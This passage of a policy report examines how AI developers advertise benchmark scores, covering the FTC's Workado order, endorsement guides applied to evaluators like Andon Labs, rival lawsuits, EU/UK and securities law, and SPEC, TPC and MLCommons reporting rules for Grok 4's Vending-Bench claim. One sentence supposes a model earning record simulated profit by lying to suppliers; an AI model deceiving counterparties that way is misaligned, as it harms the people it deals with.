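The closest FTC case involves Workado, a small company that sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They published separate results for academic and other text, and Workado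 used the academic result to sell the detector to marketers. On a mix of non-academic human and AI text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

Workado took a real number from an honest outside test and used it to sell its product for a different purpose, as AI developers also do. The FTC did not accept the use of a real number as a defense. By that reasoning, a developer that cites a vending simulation to show that its model can organize an inbox, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro, needs some evidence about inboxes. But Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's argument, and a claim of 98.3% accuracy is much more specific than a claim of general usefulness.

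The order became final in August 2025. It bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable" evidence, which it must keep. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's announcement.

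In that announcement, the FTC was selective with the test results itself. It wrote that independent testing had shown an accuracy of "just 53 percent" on general-purpose content, and one of its directors compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. A coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human texts. If the test contained equal numbers of both, and the 74.5% and 53.2% come from the same test, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly:

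correct on human texts = 2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

Workado's claim was still far from the truth for its customers. The FTC could have made that point with the 74.5%.

It is still unclear what evidence the FTC would accept for an AI performance claim. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the standard to include information about a model's training and testing, but says the standard is still developing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The privacy group EPIC urged the FTC to make Workado submit its claims to an independent auditor, but the terms the FTC announced with the final order do not include that requirement.

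Lawyers disagree about how active the FTC still is. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the FTC started more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated AI claims. Many recent cases concern claims made to businesses, which are also the main buyers of AI agents. But according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the agency has largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do, and it has canceled an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr. The cancellation is weak evidence that the FTC is retreating on performance claims, because the Rytr case was about a tool for producing fake reviews.

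The FTC's latest AI proposal concerns developers who secretly steer a model's answers toward ideological or other goals, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). It would therefore not fill the gap in rules on advertised test results.

### Is an evaluator on stage an endorser?

When Andon Labs' founders presented their findings at xAI's product launch, they were probably making an endorsement under the FTC's endorsement guides, which explain how the agency interprets the law. The guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, findings or experiences of someone other than the advertiser, and the founders were presenting their own findings.

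*Disclosure of material connections* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an advertiser to clearly disclose any connection with an endorser that might affect the endorser's credibility and that the audience would not expect. Payment and business relationships can qualify. The current guides also mention early access to a product and the chance to appear in media promotions, and Andon Labs had both. xAI disclosed on the livestream that it had contacted Andon Labs and given it early access, but its written announcement mentioned neither. There is no public record of whether xAI paid for the test, or whether the companies had already discussed the vending machine that xAI received two weeks later. Payment or such discussions would have been a stronger reason for disclosure.

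The guides also contain examples that fit evaluators surprisingly well:

- A dermatologist who endorses a product on the strength of a badly flawed study can be liable along with the advertiser, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. An expert is supposed to notice the flaws.
- A mattress seller advertises an endorsement from a chiropractic association. In the 2019 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2019), the association may rely on its own standards only if it adopted them beforehand and did not design them around that mattress.
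- A review site misleads its readers if it ranks products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site.

Andon Labs does fairly well by these examples. It published Vending-Bench five months before the Grok 4 launch, and Petersson corrected the presenter's false introduction. The Cursor case is simpler. Musk should have mentioned Cursor's ties to xAI when he promoted Grok 4.6's first place on CursorBench.

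The rules on quoting critics may apply when a developer advertises a model's test result but omits the evaluator's findings of misconduct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, an ad is deceptive if it quotes a review in a way that doesn't fairly reflect its substance. If an evaluator's main conclusion is that a model earned a record profit by lying to suppliers, a developer that quotes only the profit might break this rule. The developer could answer that a score is a measurement, not an opinion, and that it never claimed the evaluator approved of the model. That answer is stronger if the developer lists the score in a benchmark table than if it quotes the evaluator's report.

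### Lawsuits by rivals, and the UK and EU

The federal Lanham Act lets companies, but not customers, sue a competitor over false or misleading factual statements in its advertising. If an ad claims that tests prove something, the rival may be able to win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without showing that the claim itself is false. Anthropic was the obvious potential plaintiff in July 2025, because xAI had named Claude Opus 4 in a comparison. But Anthropic would have had to show that the comparison was likely to influence customers and had harmed its business, which is difficult when the comparison is one sentence in a long announcement. Developers may also hesitate to sue over something they all do.

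Rivals can complain more cheaply to the National Advertising Division, which reviews national ads on behalf of the advertising industry. It has no legal power, but it can refer a case to the FTC. eWeek's *Oracle Cited for Ads Comparing SPARC T5, IBM Power Systems* describes such a referral after a complaint by IBM. Oracle had used standard benchmark results to compare one configuration of its computers with one of IBM's, and the reviewers found this too narrow to support its broad claim of superiority. They had objected to similar Oracle ads in three earlier cases. Oracle replied that the comparison was clear and objective and the results legitimate. Developers can make the same defense when they use one simulation to suggest that a model is better at business.

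European Union law allows comparative advertising if it objectively compares features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. Average net worth in Vending-Bench is verifiable if the evaluator publishes enough information, but it may not represent how useful a model is to customers. Another EU directive bans ads that mislead consumers, including by leaving out important information.

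The United Kingdom's advertising code requires advertisers to have documentary evidence for an objective claim before the ad appears. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company that misleads consumers up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

### What changes with public shareholders

xAI was a private company when it launched Grok 4. It now belongs to SpaceX, which has public shareholders, as Anthropic does. US securities law bans false statements about facts that matter to investors. It also bans half-truths, which are statements that mislead because the company left out something important. This applied to private share sales too, but a public company has far more investors who might sue. They can usually bring a class action on the theory that the false claim distorted the share price, so they don't have to prove that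 each of them read the launch post.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, treats misrepresentations about AI as a priority, and shareholders filed several class actions over them in 2026, according to Fleischaker. An executive's posts can also lead to a lawsuit. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over posts about taking Tesla private, and Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each.

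A misleading vending score alone is unlikely to matter much to someone deciding whether to buy SpaceX or Anthropic shares, but a claim that a new model has overtaken every competitor could matter a great deal. A company that supports such a claim with several selected test results would face more legal risk than one that exaggerates a single result. A launch post can therefore be puffery to a customer and important information to an investor, although courts recognize puffery in securities cases too.

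### How the computer industry polices its benchmarks

Computer makers have argued over benchmark ads for decades, and several of their industry bodies have written detailed rules. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors and servers. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) tests databases. MLCommons runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models. The next table summarizes their rules for advertisers and compares them with those of the ARC Prize Foundation:

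| | What must accompany a score | Limits on comparisons | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | Source and date of retrieval | Same benchmark and same major release; the advertiser must state the basis | SPEC decides penalties under its own procedure |
| TPC | "As of" date and a link to the full result | No comparison with results that the TPC declares non-comparable | Letter, fine of up to $10,000, press release, expulsion |
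| MLCommons (MLPerf) | Submitter, system, version and, without a review, the word "unverified" | Compatible versions only; the advertiser must state differences such as the number of chips | Takedown within three business days, public correction, ban on future submissions |
| ARC Prize | Verification badge only beside a verified score | None for advertisers | Removal of the result, public notice, ban on future tests |

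The requirement to compare like with like would have prevented some of the mistakes in AI launches. SPEC forbids comparing scores from different major releases of a benchmark, which would rule out putting a Vending-Bench 1 score beside a Vending-Bench 2 score. It allows derived figures, such as performance per chip, if they are not presented as official SPEC scores. Profit per day in Vending-Bench would be a similar derived figure. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that compares a 16-chip system with an 8-chip system to give both chip counts in the main text, table or chart. The equivalent for Vending-Bench 1 would be to give the number of days each agent traded.

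These rules barely restrict which rivals a company chooses for comparison. In one of SPEC's own examples, a company claims the best result among computers with Art Deco paint. Competitors may call that silly, but the rules allow it because the company has stated its basis for comparison. "Best among industry-leading servers" breaks the rules because readers can't tell which servers the company means. By this standard, Z.ai could advertise GLM-5 as the best open-source model, and Google could compare Gemini 4 Hydrogen with two weaker rivals as long as it named them.

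SPEC does not require a company to update an ad when a competitor later does better, provided the ad gives the date of the comparison. The TPC treats an old press release as inactive if it has a clear date, but the release becomes active again when a company cites it in new marketing. Under rules like these, xAI could leave its July 2025 announcement online. If it used the result in a new ad, it would have to check the claim again and explain that Andon Labs had retired the test.

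### Enforcement

The TPC does more checking than the others. A certified auditor or a review board must approve a result before it joins the official list. To be certified, auditors usually have to pass an exam and may serve an apprenticeship, and the TPC can revoke their certification. They are independent contractors hired by companies that want a result approved. A check can therefore be credible even if the company under test pays for it, as long as another body sets the standard and can remove a careless auditor, but no such body oversees Andon Labs.

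Anyone who thinks an advertiser has broken the TPC's rules can ask a member or the steering committee to file a challenge. The two sides then have three days to settle the matter before the committee investigates. If the committee finds a serious enough violation, it passes the case to the full council. The council considers how far the claim departed from the facts, how many people saw it, and whether it was in a headline or deep in an article.

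Oracle broke the Transaction Processing Performance Council's (TPC) rules in 2009 with an ad in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist. The ad called Oracle's database on Sun hardware faster than a published IBM result, but Oracle had not yet published its own result. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a fine and an order to take corrective action. The fine was $10,000, according to CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*. That was small for a company of Oracle's size, so the public reprimand, with the letter to Oracle attached, was the more serious penalty.

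A dispute with the chipmaker Nvidia resembled the problems with AI scaffolds. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that Nvidia had rewritten the test's database queries in Python, published only part of the results, and compared prices with official entries. Elford, a TPC representative, said this would have been fine if Nvidia had explained the differences. Elford worked at Intel, a competitor of Nvidia, but the criticism could still be right. Competitors have the knowledge and motive to find such violations, and organizations like the TPC rely on them to do it.

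SPEC also invalidated about 2,600 Intel processor results because Intel's compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, used unfair optimizations that raised the scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. The equivalent for an agent experiment would be to withdraw a score after finding that the developer had trained its model specifically for the test.

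The organizations' main weakness is their limited power over outsiders. They can punish members and refuse future submissions, and they own the trademarks on their benchmarks' names. But trademark law generally lets anyone use a name to refer truthfully to what it names. The TPC requires its members to follow the fair-use rules but only asks the press and other non-members to do so.

### What agent evaluators require

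ARC Prize has the most developed policy among the evaluators of AI agents discussed so far. It says it created its verification program partly because companies were using scores in product launches and fundraising, and differences in data and prompts made self-reported scores hard to compare. An academic panel reviews its methods, but not each result. Under the policy, ARC Prize labels the setup in its own tables and promises to explain any missing effort level. The policy doesn't require developers to name the setup when they quote a score, so a 99.9% from one scaffold could end up beside a 7.8% from another.

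Neither Andon Labs nor Nof1 appears to publish rules on how developers may quote its results. Andon Labs already lists the number of runs and a margin of error for leading models on Vending-Bench 2. It could give developers pre-release access only if they agree to copy both into their launch tables. If a developer broke that agreement, Andon Labs would have a stronger claim under contract law than under trademark law.

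Researchers have proposed standards that would help. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended printing a standard error with every score and testing the difference between two models directly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu and colleagues published a checklist for task design, scoring and reporting. They found that an earlier version of τ-bench, the customer-service test, counted empty answers as successes on some tasks. Reporting rules can't replace a check of the test itself, because an advertiser could quote such a score with the right version, date and error margin and still mislead people.

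Most proposals for keeping evaluators independent involve disclosure and outside review. ARC Prize, for example, publishes a list of its donors and has a conflict-of-interest rule. EPIC has suggested an outside auditor, which would go further. A ban on taking developers' money would probably put a small company such as Andon Labs out of business, since it earns most of its income from them. It could instead disclose who paid for each test and whether the developer could delay or veto publication.

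### What the Grok 4 slide would have had to state

xAI would have needed to add only a few facts to its Vending-Bench claim to meet all of these standards:

| Detail | What xAI would have had to state | In its written announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Vending-Bench, as published in February 2025 | Name only |
| Number of runs | Five per model | Yes |
| Spread | Lowest and highest result, or a margin of error | No |
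| Step limit | 2,000 messages per run | No |
| Days traded | 324 for Grok 4, 132 for Claude Opus 4, 67 for the human | No |
| Human baseline | One beginner in one five-hour session | No, it said "humans" |
| Ties to the evaluator | xAI contacted Andon Labs and gave it early access; any payment | No |

These details come from different rules. SPEC and MLCommons would require the version, or at least a name that identifies it. MLCommons' rule on chips is the nearest equivalent to a rule on days. The FTC's standards support correcting the human baseline and disclosing the ties. The spread comes from Miller's proposal, and none of the marketing rules described here requires it.

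The full disclosure could have looked like this:

> On Vending-Bench (February 2025 version, limit of 2,000 messages), Grok 4 averaged a net worth of $4,694 and Claude Opus 4 averaged $2,077, over five runs each. One human beginner reached $844 in five hours. Grok 4 traded for an average of 324 days and Opus 4 for 132, while the human traded for 67. Andon Labs ran the test after xAI contacted it and provided early access. These results are as of July 9, 2025.

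This takes about 65 words and leaves out only any payment and the spread, which Andon Labs could have supplied from its records. Grok 4 would still have ranked first, with more than twice the net worth of Opus 4, but an attentive reader could have divided the money by the number of days.

In a legal challenge to the original claim, the plural "humans" would be the easiest part to attack, because it overstates the evidence and xAI could have checked it in the published paper. The missing days are more important, but a case about them would depend on what customers inferred. xAI's best defense is that few people would choose an AI model because of a simulated vending machine. But xAI used the result to introduce the model's "real world" abilities, which weakens that defense.

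### What stricter rules would cost

Outside review takes time, and AI developers release models quickly. MLCommons makes companies that skip its review wait until two weeks after the official results come out. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared six days after Gemini 3 Pro, so a two-week wait would have kept Google from announcing its vending result before the next major launch. Adding the missing details to the Grok 4 slide would not have caused such a delay. Andon Labs had already published the message limit and the human result, and could have taken the number of days and the spread from its own records.

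More precise scores would cost more. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

new margin ≈ old margin × √(old number of runs ÷ new number of runs)

Increasing the number of runs from five to 20 would cut GPT-6 Astra's margin of error on Vending-Bench 2 from $1,074 to about $537. At $810 a run, it would also raise the computing cost from about $4,050 to $16,200. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a small evaluator that tests dozens of models may not be able to.

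If Andon Labs made strict demands, a developer could choose an easier evaluator or publish an in-house test. This is a more serious problem than the cost, because evaluators compete for developers' attention and pre-release access. Common rules for several evaluators would make it harder for developers to avoid strict demands by switching. SPEC and the TPC have an advantage because computer makers belong to them and agreed to rules that also bind their competitors. AI developers could do the same for agent experiments, though they would then have a say in rules about their own advertising.

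Rules can also be too strict. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results from its separate safety test for AI models. This stops developers from advertising the best of many practice attempts, but it also stops critics from publishing bad results that a developer would rather hide. A similar ban on Vending-Bench could have prevented an outsider from rerunning the test with a fixed number of days and publishing the difference. MLPerf's "unverified" label would suit agent experiments better, because readers can still see an unchecked score and are warned that it is unchecked.
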